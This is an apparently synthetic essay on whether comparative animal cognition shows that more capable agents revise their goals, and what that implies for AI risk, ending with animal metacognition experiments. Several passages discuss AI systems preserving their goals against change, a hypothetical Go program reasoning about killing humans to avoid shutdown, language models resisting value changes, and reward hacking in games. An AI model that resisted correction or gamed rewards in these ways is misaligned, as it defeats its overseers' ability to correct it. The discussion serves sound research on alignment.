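# What comparative animal cognition shows about capability and the ability to revise one's own goals

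## The question and what would count as an answer

Comparative cognition is the study of how different species, including humans, take in, store and use information. Most of its results concern particular abilities, such as what a jay remembers about hidden food or whether a chimpanzee understands what a rival can see. Some writers on artificial intelligence have drawn on a much broader pattern. Humans solve a wider range of problems than any other animal, and they also seem to ask most often whether what they want is worth wanting. If these two traits go together for a reason, a machine that far surpassed humans at solving problems might question its goals more than people question theirs, and drop the bad ones.

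In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) writes that humans seem more inclined than "cognitively lesser animals" to look at their lives and ambitions from outside. He adds that, "extrapolating wildly", one might expect a superintelligent AI, meaning one far beyond humans in nearly every domain, to do so even more. He puts little weight on this, calls the question open, and thinks the answer may depend on how designers happen to build the system.

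Other writers have suggested similar ideas. The physicist Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, sees hints that the tendency to change goals grows with intelligence, but his evidence is that children outgrow the television programmes they loved, which compares ages within one species. He also asks readers whether they would keep improving anthills if ants had built them for that purpose. Most people would say no, but the example assumes a mind with human tastes. The philosopher Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, discusses the intuition that willingness to reconsider one's deepest goals is a hallmark of intelligence, and concedes that it settles little because the only intelligence people really know is their own. Other animals are the obvious place to look for more cases.

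Written out in steps, the comparative argument runs as follows:

1. Species differ in general capability, that is, in how well they solve problems across many unrelated domains, as opposed to skill at one task.
2. The more capable species reflect on their goals and revise them more.
3. This pattern is lawlike, and no accident of a few lineages.
4. So a machine more capable than humans would reflect on its goals and revise them more than humans do.

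Even the argument's first step is less secure than it sounds, because it needs something like a ranking of animals by mental ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) says that researchers in the field tend to avoid asking which animals are smarter, and often say they care more about how well an animal's abilities suit its surroundings. Darwin thought the mental difference between humans and the higher animals was one of degree, which suggests a ranking, but he also described natural selection as adjustment to circumstances rather than progress up a scale. The claim about revising goals has a different weakness: the everyday word "goal" covers far too much.

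### Goals, metacognition and the orthogonality thesis

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to another goal. Someone who saves money to buy a flat near her daughter has two instrumental goals, the money and the flat, and perhaps one final goal, being close to her daughter. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) observes that any intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns. But an agent that changed its final goals would usually do less to achieve its current ones, so it has a reason to protect them. The tendency to do so is called goal integrity. An animal's quickness at finding new means is therefore not, by itself, evidence about its final goals.

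Goal flexibility is the broadest term and covers any change in what an agent pursues, including new means, new priorities or a new value placed on an outcome, whatever the cause. Reflective goal revision is much narrower and requires that the agent change a final goal because it has considered that goal and found reason against it. A head injury that alters someone's ambitions doesn't qualify, and neither does reflecting on one's ambitions and keeping them all.

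Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes, and it has two forms. Procedural metacognition works through feelings such as uncertainty and requires no concepts of mental states; a person who hesitates over a half-remembered phone number is using it. Declarative metacognition represents one's own beliefs or desires as beliefs or desires, as when someone thinks "I believe the shop shuts at six, but I may have that wrong". Reflective goal revision seems to need the declarative form, because an agent can't find fault with a desire it isn't aware of having. Awareness alone is not enough, since many people know exactly what they want but never ask whether they should want it.

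Recognizing one's own uncertainty, revising a belief and revising a goal are three different achievements. A walker who feels unsure of the path may recognize that she is uncertain. If she reads a sign about a broken bridge, she may revise a belief. If she decides that collecting summits is a poor use of her life, she has revised a goal. The comparative argument is about revising goals, which neither of the other two achievements guarantees.

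The best-known claim on the opposing side is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle accompany almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be unintelligent will not stay intelligent for long.

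To keep the question empirical, the measure of general capability has to leave out the ability to reflect on goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that intelligence in the fuller, human sense includes this ability, and perhaps it does. But if the measure included it, capable species would reflect on their goals more by definition, and there would be no need to study animals to find out.

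### Five kinds of goal change

Several quite different events can look, from outside, like an agent changing its goal:

- A change of means. A girl who learns that she has a peanut allergy stops eating peanuts, in an example from Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*; presumably she wanted to stay well all along.
- A change of priority among existing goals. A grazing deer catches the scent of a wolf and runs, with its appetite for grass intact.
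- A change in an outcome's value through experience. A rat that falls ill after a new food later avoids the taste.
- Acting against a present desire. A dog sits still in front of a biscuit until its owner gives the word, wanting the biscuit throughout.
- Reflective goal revision. A campaigner gives up a political cause because she has come to think the cause itself was not worth serving, and devotes herself to her family.

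There is no reason to assume that each of these is a step towards the next. An animal whose tastes change readily with experience may have little self-control, and a person with strong self-control may never examine the goal it serves. Häggström describes a heroin addict who robs his own mother to pay for the next dose as about the closest human equivalent to a perfectly single-minded machine. Such a person can be very inventive about getting the drug without ever reconsidering that goal.

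Sorting cases this way also makes the human examples look less clear-cut. Müller and Cannon mention an adult who lets a young child win at chess, and a player who leaves the board because something more important has come up. Both are good examples of intelligent behaviour, but they look like changes of priority. The adult, for instance, presumably cared about the child's enjoyment before the game began. Tegmark points to contraception as a case in which the human brain rebels against the genes' "goal" of replication. But replication was never the person's own goal. Tegmark himself says that people are loyal only to their feelings, and a couple who use birth control have found a way to get something they want without something they don't, which is closer to a change of means.

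The hardest case comes from Bostrom. Someone decides to have a child, foreseeing that they will come to value the child for its own sake, although they don't feel that way yet and may not even like children. The person gains a new final goal, and they chose it knowingly. But the change comes mostly from living with the child, and the parent need not have found anything wrong with their earlier goals. The case seems to fall between the rat's changed taste and the campaigner's change of mind.

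Humans may still revise their goals on reflection, but a fair comparison has to hold them to the same standard as other animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Cameron Buckner's term for failing to do this, "anthropofabulation", which means exaggerating human abilities and then marking animals down for lacking them. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count every change in an animal's behaviour as a revised goal, which would make nearly all animals seem reflective.

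### What would make the link lawlike

Suppose that capable species did turn out to revise their goals more. Four conditions seem reasonable before anyone calls the link a law.

The link between general capability and goal revision should appear in several separate lineages. Biologists call it convergence when distantly related lineages evolve a similar trait separately, as birds, bats and insects did with wings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives a possible mental example in scrub jays and cuttlefish, whose lineages split more than 550 million years ago. The jays remember where and when they hid a particular food, and cuttlefish appear to keep track of what they have eaten, where and when. If general capability and goal revision had risen together in apes, crows and octopuses, coincidence would be a poor explanation. If they rose together only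 in humans, that single case could be a coincidence. The philosopher Paul Griffiths, cited in the same entry, argues that convergence is harder to establish than inheritance from a common ancestor, because one has to know a lot about the constraints under which each trait evolved.

The link should also be graded, so that moderately capable species revise their goals to a moderate degree. A sharp threshold could in principle be a law, but if only humans were above it, nobody could distinguish an effect of capability from an effect of language or anything else peculiar to humans.

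It should also survive control for ancestry, ecology and test method. Related species resemble each other through shared descent, so twenty species of monkey are not twenty independent pieces of evidence (a problem called phylogenetic non-independence). An animal that hides food for the winter may control its appetites well for reasons that have little to do with capability in general. A test that relies on sight will underrate a species that relies mainly on smell. Captive apes with long experience of people develop skills, such as pointing, that their wild relatives don't show, so an apparent difference between species may come from a difference in upbringing.

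Last, a known mechanism should explain why the link between capability and goal revision would hold outside the species sampled. Apes, crows, parrots and dolphins all have reputations for cleverness and are all warm-blooded, but nobody expects a clever machine to be warm-blooded, because we know roughly what warm blood does for an animal and that a computer doesn't need it. We don't have equivalent knowledge about goal revision, though there are candidate mechanisms. Tegmark suggests that improving one's picture of the world is in tension with keeping one's goals, since a better picture may reveal that an old goal was confused. His example is a machine told to get as many souls as possible into heaven, which then discovers that there are no souls. This mechanism could apply to machines because it concerns learning in general rather than brains or evolution. However, goal integrity, the tendency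 of an agent to preserve its current goals, is also a general mechanism and would work against revision.

The demand for a mechanism is probably the most important of the four when applying findings about animals to machines. Machines differ from the animals sampled in nearly every respect. They have no biological ancestors and no ecology, and people chose their training. A pattern could hold across every living vertebrate and still depend on something that all vertebrates share and machines lack.

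### Why a law would matter for AI risk

One well-known argument for existential risk from AI, meaning a risk to humanity's survival, assumes that a superintelligent system could have bad goals and keep them. A law drawn from animals that connected capability with reflective goal revision would make that assumption less likely to hold, but it would not refute the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what is possible in principle. The philosopher Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that if superintelligent systems very probably, but not necessarily, had good goals, the thesis as worded would survive, but the argument for existential risk would lose much of its force. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a similar point from the sceptical side, arguing that a theoretical possibility has too often been treated as a claim about how likely hostile AI is.

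That conclusion is reassuring only if agents who revise their goals tend to revise them for the better, and none of the four steps shows that they do. Totschnig, who thinks a general AI may well come to change its final goal, describes this as both good and bad news. Such a machine would not turn the world into paper clips merely because somebody told it to make paper clips, but it would not keep following a good instruction either. A law of goal revision would therefore give a developer who had managed to give a system decent goals a reason to worry.

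A correlation alone would bear on this much less. Suppose that capable animals also have long childhoods or live in complicated groups, and that this is what causes them to revise their goals more. The correlation would still be real and would help predict what a newly studied primate might do, but it would apply to a machine only to the extent that the machine shared the underlying cause. Dung likewise allows that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI systems even if they are entangled in humans, because training may fix what a system aims at separately from how well it reasons.

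Even if the comparative evidence supported no law linking capability to goal revision, a particular AI system might still revise its goals because of how its developers built it or what they trained it on. Without such a law, there would be one less reason to expect capable machines in general to revise their goals, and the case for expecting it would rest on arguments that don't use evidence from animals.

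## Philosophical arguments for and against a necessary link

Müller and Cannon come close to the view that questioning one's goals is part of being intelligent, which would make it unnecessary to study crows or chimpanzees to predict what a superintelligent machine would do. They criticize the standard argument for existential risk from AI, which they reduce to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They are willing to accept both premises, but argue that the conclusion doesn't follow because each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. The first concerns "general" intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, while the second concerns "instrumental" intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one already has.

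The argument still faces a problem if it uses the instrumental meaning throughout. Programs such as AlphaZero already play chess and Go far better than any person, but they endanger nobody because their calculations cover only the board. A dangerous Go program would have to consider the wider world, including its power supply and the people who might cut it off. Müller and Cannon imagine such a program, "AlphaGo+++". People worried about AI would grant that it could realize it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet on the standard picture, it never concludes that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They think a program that can reason about its off switch should also be able to reason about its goal.

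Häggström replies that a thought can be out of reach either because an agent cannot consider it or because the agent considers it and rejects it. A superintelligent machine could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would stop it from believing so. He argues that, for an agent that values only Go victories, it is just as false that killing everyone is bad, other things (including its victories) being equal. This argument works only if "bad" means "bad for the agent's own goal", and Häggström accepts that objective moral truths, if there are any, could change this conclusion.

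### Four ways to keep a bad goal

Müller and Cannon also set out four ways in which an agent with human-like general intelligence might nevertheless stay with a bad goal. Häggström answers each of them:

| How the agent might keep its goal | Häggström's answer |
| --- | --- |
| It is unable to reflect on its goals | Impossible for a superintelligence, which by definition can do any thinking that humans can |
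| It is able to reflect but would not | It would very likely reflect on its instrumental goals; how often it would reflect on its final goal is an open question |
| It would reflect but never revise | Close to the truth: revision would be rare outside certain bargaining situations |
| It would revise but not act on the new goal | Impossible, because an AI's goal just is whatever it acts to achieve |

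Müller and Cannon object that all four conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This fact proves that a general intelligence can do these things, but not that every general intelligence must.

Häggström's answer to the last possibility also has a drawback. Under his definition, a man who decides that money isn't worth pursuing but keeps working eighty-hour weeks has not changed his goal. Many people would say that he has changed his goal but is failing to act on the new one. Still, the strict definition suits research on animals, which can show a change of goal only through their behavior.

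Häggström's aside about "cognitively lesser animals", in which he warns about "extrapolating wildly", belongs to the second possibility. It is about how often agents reflect on their final goals, and he argues that reflection would hardly ever lead a superintelligence to adopt a new one. So even if reflection increased steadily from mice to monkeys to humans to machines, he would expect a machine to examine its final goal often and nearly always keep it.

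### Why a paperclip maximiser would keep making paperclips

His reason is goal integrity, and the usual illustration is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose something prompts it to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its reasoning would go like this:

1. To compare the two goals, it needs a standard for what makes one goal better than another.
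2. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so the only standard it has is the number of paperclips.
3. It therefore predicts how many paperclips there will be if it keeps its goal, and how many if it becomes a protector of ecosystems.
4. A protector of ecosystems would make few paperclips, so the machine keeps its goal.

In a hypothetical case, the machine might expect a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal, and a thousand paperclips plus a thriving rainforest if it switches. It would keep its goal because it places no value on the rainforest. More generally, if U is whatever the agent values now, the agent will switch only when E[U | switch] > E[U | keep], where E is the expected amount. Neither amount includes the merits of the new goal. A more intelligent machine would predict both amounts more accurately, but that would give it no reason to start valuing rainforests. Some language models do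 resist changes to their values, which is what one would expect from goal integrity.

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use similar reasoning to separate beliefs from goals in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. If it keeps mispredicting biology experiments, it has a reason to correct itself, because good predictions help with almost any goal. If it examines its wish for giant cheesecakes, it finds that the wish leads to giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants. On this view, growing capability should make agents better at revising beliefs but no more likely to revise final goals. Evidence that chimpanzees revise their beliefs would then be weak evidence about whether they, or any cleverer animal, could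 revise a goal.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't look beyond its goal and see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that a machine which did so had never been a true paperclip maximiser, and that its real goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you come across a worthier goal". This reasoning would protect the theory from any counterexample. It would also imply that no human has ever revised a final goal, since a campaigner who gives up her cause because she no longer thinks it worth serving must always have had the final goal of doing whatever was most worthwhile. Häggström admits that his answer is a little circular, since it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

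### Bargains and threats

Even a true paperclip maximiser would sometimes give up its goal. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures the maximiser and offers to build and look after a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across. The maximiser adopts the new goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

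The need to make believable promises can also give an AI reason to change its own goals, as Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) explain in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. Suppose an AI promises a woman called Alice a reward for treating it well. Once she has done so, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't believe the promise and treats the AI badly. If the AI could visibly rewrite itself to hate breaking its word, Alice would trust it, and the AI would end up better off even by its original goal. The method works when the agent expects the change to serve its old goal, when it cares how others treat it, and when those others can at least partly observe its goals.

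These are real changes of final goal, and an agent needs some intelligence to see the advantage in them. They hardly count as reflective goal revision, though, because the agent gives up its goal for what it gets in return, without ever finding anything wrong with paperclips.

Such changes also would not become steadily more common as capability grows, because they depend mostly on an agent's power relative to others. Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than any other to leave its goals alone, because it needn't worry about how others treat it. They expect an agent with a few strong rivals to make some changes, and an agent among many equals in fierce competition to abandon nearly all of its original goal.

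### Agents without one fixed final goal

The argument from goal integrity works well for the paperclip maximiser because it has exactly one final goal and knows what it is. People may not be like that, and Häggström says it is debatable whether they have final goals at all. He suggests that their readiness to change direction may be a symptom of confusion rather than of greater intelligence. On this account, people can't see clearly what they want, so they try one life goal after another until something fits, and others can easily influence them. This is a serious alternative to the idea that capability makes humans flexible. If it is right, a species could become more capable and less inclined to revise its goals, provided it also came to understand itself better.

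Yudkowsky and Soares describe people in a similar way, with less emphasis on confusion. Someone drives to the shop only because she needs groceries, but after a hundred trips she has grown fond of the route and misses it when she moves to another city. She now values the route for itself, not just as a means of getting groceries. People have also come to care about the victims of slavery after years of seeing no reason to. In the simplest form of decision theory, new information changes what an agent expects its actions to achieve, but never how much it values the results.

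Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI that can modify itself to go on changing its preferences, using its current ones to decide which to keep, until it reaches a state it has little wish to alter. Small accidents along the way could send it in very different directions. As a human parallel, Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their adult outlook partly to a single thought they had one day at age five, six or seven. If this is right, goal revision might increase for a while as agents gain the ability to examine and rebuild themselves, and then more or less stop. An experimenter who compared only animals and humans could see just the increase and wrongly conclude that more capable agents always revise their goals more.

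Another question is whether smarter agents revise their goals for the better. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that smarter, wiser people arguably tend to resolve their inner conflicts in kinder ways, but they regard this as a fact about some humans rather than about minds in general. They point out that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined probably becomes more dangerous. An agent fixes what it already considers a flaw, and the killer may not consider his cruelty one.

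Dung tries to fit humans into the theory of goal integrity by treating basic biological drives as their final goals. He notes that people don't revise the goal of eating or breathing, so in this respect they would be no different from a paperclip maximiser. Even a hunger striker fits this suggestion fairly well, since she refuses food but stays hungry. But rats, apes and people share most of these drives. If drives are the only final goals, no species ever revises its final goals, and there is no difference between species to explain. Nearly everything people mean by rethinking their lives would count as a change of means rather than of final goals.

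The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, draws a much more hopeful conclusion from unsettled goals. He argues that even "maximise paperclips" is an incomplete instruction. It leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that will never hold any paper because the machine has used up all the paper and all the people. Programmers can't settle every such case in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

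This leads to what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason looks like the real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Häggström's reply to Lindenfors amounts to accepting the first half of the dilemma. Petersen's solution is coherence, meaning how well an agent's goals, plans and beliefs fit together when none of them is immune to change. He argues that coherence can guide reasoning about goals but is too formal to be a goal itself.

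Petersen then needs several more steps to get from coherence to ethics. A coherent agent makes plans that its future selves will go along with. Because software can copy and split itself, there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and a separate descendant or, by the same logic, between the AI and the designers whose purposes it inherited. Working out its own goal would therefore involve working out what its designers wanted, and eventually what everyone wants, which Petersen thinks is close to ethical reasoning. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%, because each step is plausible but the combination is less so. He also admits that a very simple goal, such as copying one precisely specified paperclip, might need no learning.

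The early steps of Petersen's argument are stronger than the later ones. Deciding that staples don't count as paperclips makes a goal more specific without giving it up, and a machine could settle every such question and still turn people into paperclips. But Petersen has found a factor separate from capability, which is how vague an agent's goals are. "Be a good friend" leaves far more to work out than "find water". If reflection on final goals grows out of filling in vague ones, it should appear mainly in species whose goals are vague enough to need it, however good other species are at solving problems.

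### Whether intelligence and values can come apart

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) argues against the orthogonality thesis by denying that intelligence and values are separate. He argues that they evolved together in living creatures. A bacterium changes course when it senses less food, and an animal spits out a bitter berry that may be poisonous. Such preferences stand in for natural selection by ruling out a bad move before it proves fatal. Evolution later added more abstract and longer-term preferences, but never merged them into a single measure of value.

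Heylighen thinks that any intelligence has to ignore nearly all its options, and needs values to select the few worth considering. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, far too many for any computer to examine, and everyday life offers even more possibilities. A machine that tested every possible step against one overriding goal would never finish. Heylighen concludes that the paperclip scenario is wildly implausible, and that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values together with human knowledge.

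Even if he is right that intelligence requires values, it doesn't follow that it requires good values, or that an intelligent agent revises the ones it has. A weasel's values serve it well by directing its attention to whatever helps it catch rabbits. Heylighen's account of how animals set goals has a similar limit. He uses "autotely" for the ability to choose goals consciously on the basis of one's own values, and he credits it to humans and "probably other mammals", which is more than most writers in this debate would allow. A dog that sets out to find its absent owner might qualify. But an agent can have autotely without questioning the values it uses to choose its goals.

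Dung draws the opposite conclusion, based on how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward and the system learns to obtain as much of it as possible. Almost any reward will work if the system receives it often enough to learn from. Some systems have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing as the designers intended. In such cases, skill and goal look quite independent. Dung leaves open whether the same is true of abilities as broad as a superintelligence would have, since only some rewards may be able to produce them.

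Dung also considers the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning what matters morally and learning about the world depend on each other. Part of Railton's evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If he is right, highly capable agents will tend to understand morality. Dung replies that they might not care about it. For example, a superintelligence could write excellent ethics papers without wanting to act on them.

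One possible link is that moral knowledge motivates those who have it. Häggström says this link would require three things to be true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them feels compelled to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but parts of it are quite popular among metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% favoured the view that sincere moral judgements motivate.

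Dung argues that the two views together would still not guarantee a moral superintelligence, because the view about motivation concerns what counts as a sincere judgement. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, defenders of this view would say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that would not make the machine any less dangerous.

### Three theories of self-government

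Most of these arguments say little about particular species. Three well-known theories say more, because they rank agents by how far they govern themselves.

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette may also want not to want it. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one you act on, and he thinks having such volitions is what makes someone a person. He calls a creature without them a "wanton". He compares two drug addicts, one who hates his craving but gives in to it and one who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. According to course notes from Pomona College, neither has free will in Frankfurt's sense, because neither acts on a desire that he wants to act on.

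Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare report that Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and all children as wantons, meaning beings without second-order volitions. The notes object that an adult without such volitions would surely still be a person. Frankfurt's theory predicts a sharp boundary between humans past childhood, who can object to their own desires and try to change them, and all other species, which cannot, however clever they are. It gives no reason to expect this ability to increase gradually with capability, because a wanton can be very good at working out how to get what it wants, and could even be superintelligent. Frankfurt's example of the unwilling addict also shows that a person can reject a desire and still be unable to get rid of it.

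Frankfurt (2005) later wrote that there is a "strong likelihood" that no other animal worries about what it is really like or what it is up to. This would be hard to test, because an ape that pushes a treat out of its own reach may be resisting a desire without minding that it has that desire.

In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Christine Korsgaard (2010) argues that morality requires "normative self-government", the capacity to be moved to do something by the thought that one ought to do it. She thinks biologists who see the beginnings of morality in the altruism of apes pay too little attention to the form that moral motivation takes. A chimpanzee may help a companion because it wants to, whereas a person may help because she thinks she should, even while wishing she could go home. *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a commentary on Korsgaard's ethics, quotes her view that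 we can turn our attention to our own mental activities, which enables us to "distance ourselves from them, and to call them into question".

Korsgaard's theory suggests that people can reject almost any desire on principle, even the desire for safety, whereas other animals change their goals only when their desires change. Kindness in apes would not be evidence against this theory, because it concerns whether an animal can ask if a desire gives it a good reason to act. Solving a wide range of problems may not require asking that question. Being able to act on principle also wouldn't guarantee good principles. Petersen mentions the view that anyone who acts consistently is thereby ethical, which he thinks Korsgaard defends best. He cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard as an opponent of this view, since Gibbard holds that a thoroughly consistent Caligula could aim for as much suffering as possible.

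Frankfurt and Korsgaard both separate humans from all other animals. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the comparative psychologist Michael Tomasello describes four types of agency in the order he thinks they evolved. The abilities in the table follow a summary in Econlib's *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*, and the last column is an inference from Tomasello's theory, not a claim he makes.

| Type of agency | Where it first appeared | What it added | Change of goal one would expect |
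| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates | Setting goals instead of merely reacting | Switching from one drive to another |
| Intentional | Early mammals | Changing strategy | New means to the same ends |
| Rational | Early apes | Predicting others from one's own tendencies | Reconsidering a choice and the beliefs behind it |
| Shared, or socially normative | Early humans | Pursuing a goal jointly with others | Giving up a private aim for an agreed one |

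In *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, Tomasello (2022) proposes that mammals in general have one layer of control that supervises their behaviour and can hold back an impulse. Great apes, he argues, have a second, "reflective" layer that supervises their decision-making. The experiments he cites for this second layer concern apes that feel uncertain, look for missing information or reconsider a belief. No ape in these experiments examines one of its goals and drops it.

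The human stage comes closest to goal revision, and it depends on cooperation. emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency*, a summary of one of Tomasello's chapters, contrasts chimpanzees with young children. When chimpanzees kill a monkey together, each grabs as much meat as it can, and the hunters get no preference over those who merely turned up. Children as young as three will agree to work together on a task that needs two people. A partner who expects someone to keep an agreement gives that person a reason to question what they want at the moment. If this is how humans came to examine their goals, a highly intelligent but solitary animal might never do so.

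Tomasello's theory allows for intermediate stages, so it is the most compatible of the three with a gradual link between capability and goal revision. However, all four of his stages lie on the lineage that leads to humans. Crows, parrots and octopuses belong to other lineages, so the sequence can't show whether high capability comes with goal revision wherever it evolves.

### Possibility and frequency

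Argument alone can settle, or nearly settle, what is possible. The idea of a paperclip maximiser, a highly capable agent that keeps a terrible goal, seems coherent. If it is, an agent can be generally capable without reflecting on its goals and revising them. Müller and Cannon can refuse to call such an agent intelligent in the full sense, but that would only be a choice about how to use the word, and the agent would be just as dangerous.

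The bargaining cases don't overturn this result. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis, that almost any intelligence can go with almost any goal in every environment, from a weak one, that the two can go together in at least one environment. Their examples count only against the strong thesis. Refuting the weak one would take an argument that applied in every environment, such as a successful defence of Häggström's Tall Order.

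How often capable agents revise their goals is a separate question. Häggström, crediting the researcher Stuart Armstrong, imagines an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals and asks where such paths can end. They can end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but they all end in the same place if every intelligent agent discovers and obeys one true morality. The number of end points could also be somewhere in between, and the argument doesn't establish what it is. Petersen's 30% reflects his confidence in his own premises, not an estimate from a sample of agents.

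To improve on these arguments, we would have to find out whether real agents have a single fixed goal, whether they have any view of their own desires, and whether cooperation changes what they want. These are questions about actual minds, and most of the minds we can study belong to other animals.

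## Opt-out and betting experiments on animals' knowledge of their own uncertainty

Comparative psychologists have spent about thirty years testing whether animals recognize their own uncertainty. To reflect on and revise one's own goals seems to require awareness of one's own mind, and these experiments are among the most direct attempts to find that awareness in other species.

An animal can't say that it is unsure, so experimenters give it something useful to do when it is, such as pressing a paddle to skip a hard trial, and check whether it does this at the right moments.

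### How the tests work

In an opt-out test, the subject may decline a trial for a smaller or safer payoff. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, describes one that he and his colleague Foote gave to rats in 2007. Each trial went like this:

1. The rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds. It had learned to press one lever after a short noise (up to 3.62 seconds) and another after a long one (at least 4.42 seconds).
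2. Before the levers appeared, two small openings lit up. The rat could poke its nose into one to take the test or into the other to decline it.
3. If it took the test, the right lever earned six food pellets and the wrong lever earned nothing.
4. If it declined, it got three pellets for certain.
5. On some trials only the first opening lit up, so the rat had to take the test.

A rat that can tell when it doesn't know the answer should decline most often when the noise's length is near the border between short and long. It should also be more accurate on tests it chooses than on forced tests, because the forced ones include those it would have declined. Data from three rats fit both predictions, and the gap in accuracy was widest for the difficult noises.

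A rat that takes the test earns six pellets if it is right and none if it is wrong, while a rat that opts out always gets three. Taking the test is therefore better on average only if the rat's chance of being right is above one half. With two levers, a random press is right half the time, so even a rat with no idea of the answer averages three pellets on the test, the same as it would get by opting out. An animal that doesn't mind a gamble therefore has little reason to opt out.

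In a betting test, the animal answers first and then bets on its answer. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, used this method with two rhesus macaques. In the memory version, a monkey saw a series of pictures, then nine pictures at once, and had to touch the one that had appeared in the series. Before finding out whether it was right, it chose between two icons to bet tokens, which it could exchange for food. If it chose the high-risk icon, it gained three tokens for a correct answer and lost three for a wrong one. If it chose the low-risk icon, it always gained one token.

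A high bet earns an average of 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3 tokens, so it beats the safe token only when the monkey has more than a two-in-three chance of being right. The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after wrong ones, even though they had not yet received feedback.

*Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) sets out four criteria that many researchers have since adopted and that both methods can meet. The animal must do something that the experimenter can score for accuracy, and its accuracy must vary. It must also have a second response, such as declining or betting low, that could reflect how well it is doing. Finally, the experimenter must check that the animal uses this response on the trials it tends to get wrong. Hampton stresses that an animal can meet all four criteria without introspection.

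### Results from dolphins to honey bees

In 1995, the psychologist J. David Smith and his co-workers published the first such study, which tested a single bottlenose dolphin. The dolphin had to press the left paddle after a tone of 2,100 hertz and the right paddle after any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. Pressing a third paddle replaced the current trial with a very easy one. The dolphin hardly touched the third paddle after low tones and pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 hertz, where it made most of its mistakes.

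In a 2001 experiment, Hampton tested the memory of two rhesus monkeys. A monkey studied an image, waited, and then chose whether to take a test in which it had to pick out that image from several others. A correct answer earned a favourite food, and declining the test earned a less attractive one. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. They declined more often after long delays, and they declined the great majority of tests when Hampton had shown them no image. Crystal writes that researchers came to regard this design as the gold standard, and he and Foote modelled their rat experiment on it.

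Pigeons have done less well. Inman and Shettleworth reported some signs of metacognition in 1999 when the birds could see the test and the opt-out key together, but the signs disappeared when the birds had to decide before seeing the test. Beran (2019), in *Animal Metacognition*, thinks the evidence for pigeons has become stronger since 2009. In one of the newer experiments, however, pigeons were more accurate on chosen than on forced tests only after extended training. Learning by trial and error which tests to avoid would also take long training.

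Honey bees can also pass a version of the opt-out test. In *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, Perry and Barron (2013) gave free-flying bees a visual task that rewarded correct choices and punished wrong ones. The bees could leave without choosing. They left more often on difficult trials, succeeded more often when they could leave, and also opted out of difficult trials in a new task. Perry and Barron discussed whether simple association could explain the results and did not claim to have settled the question.

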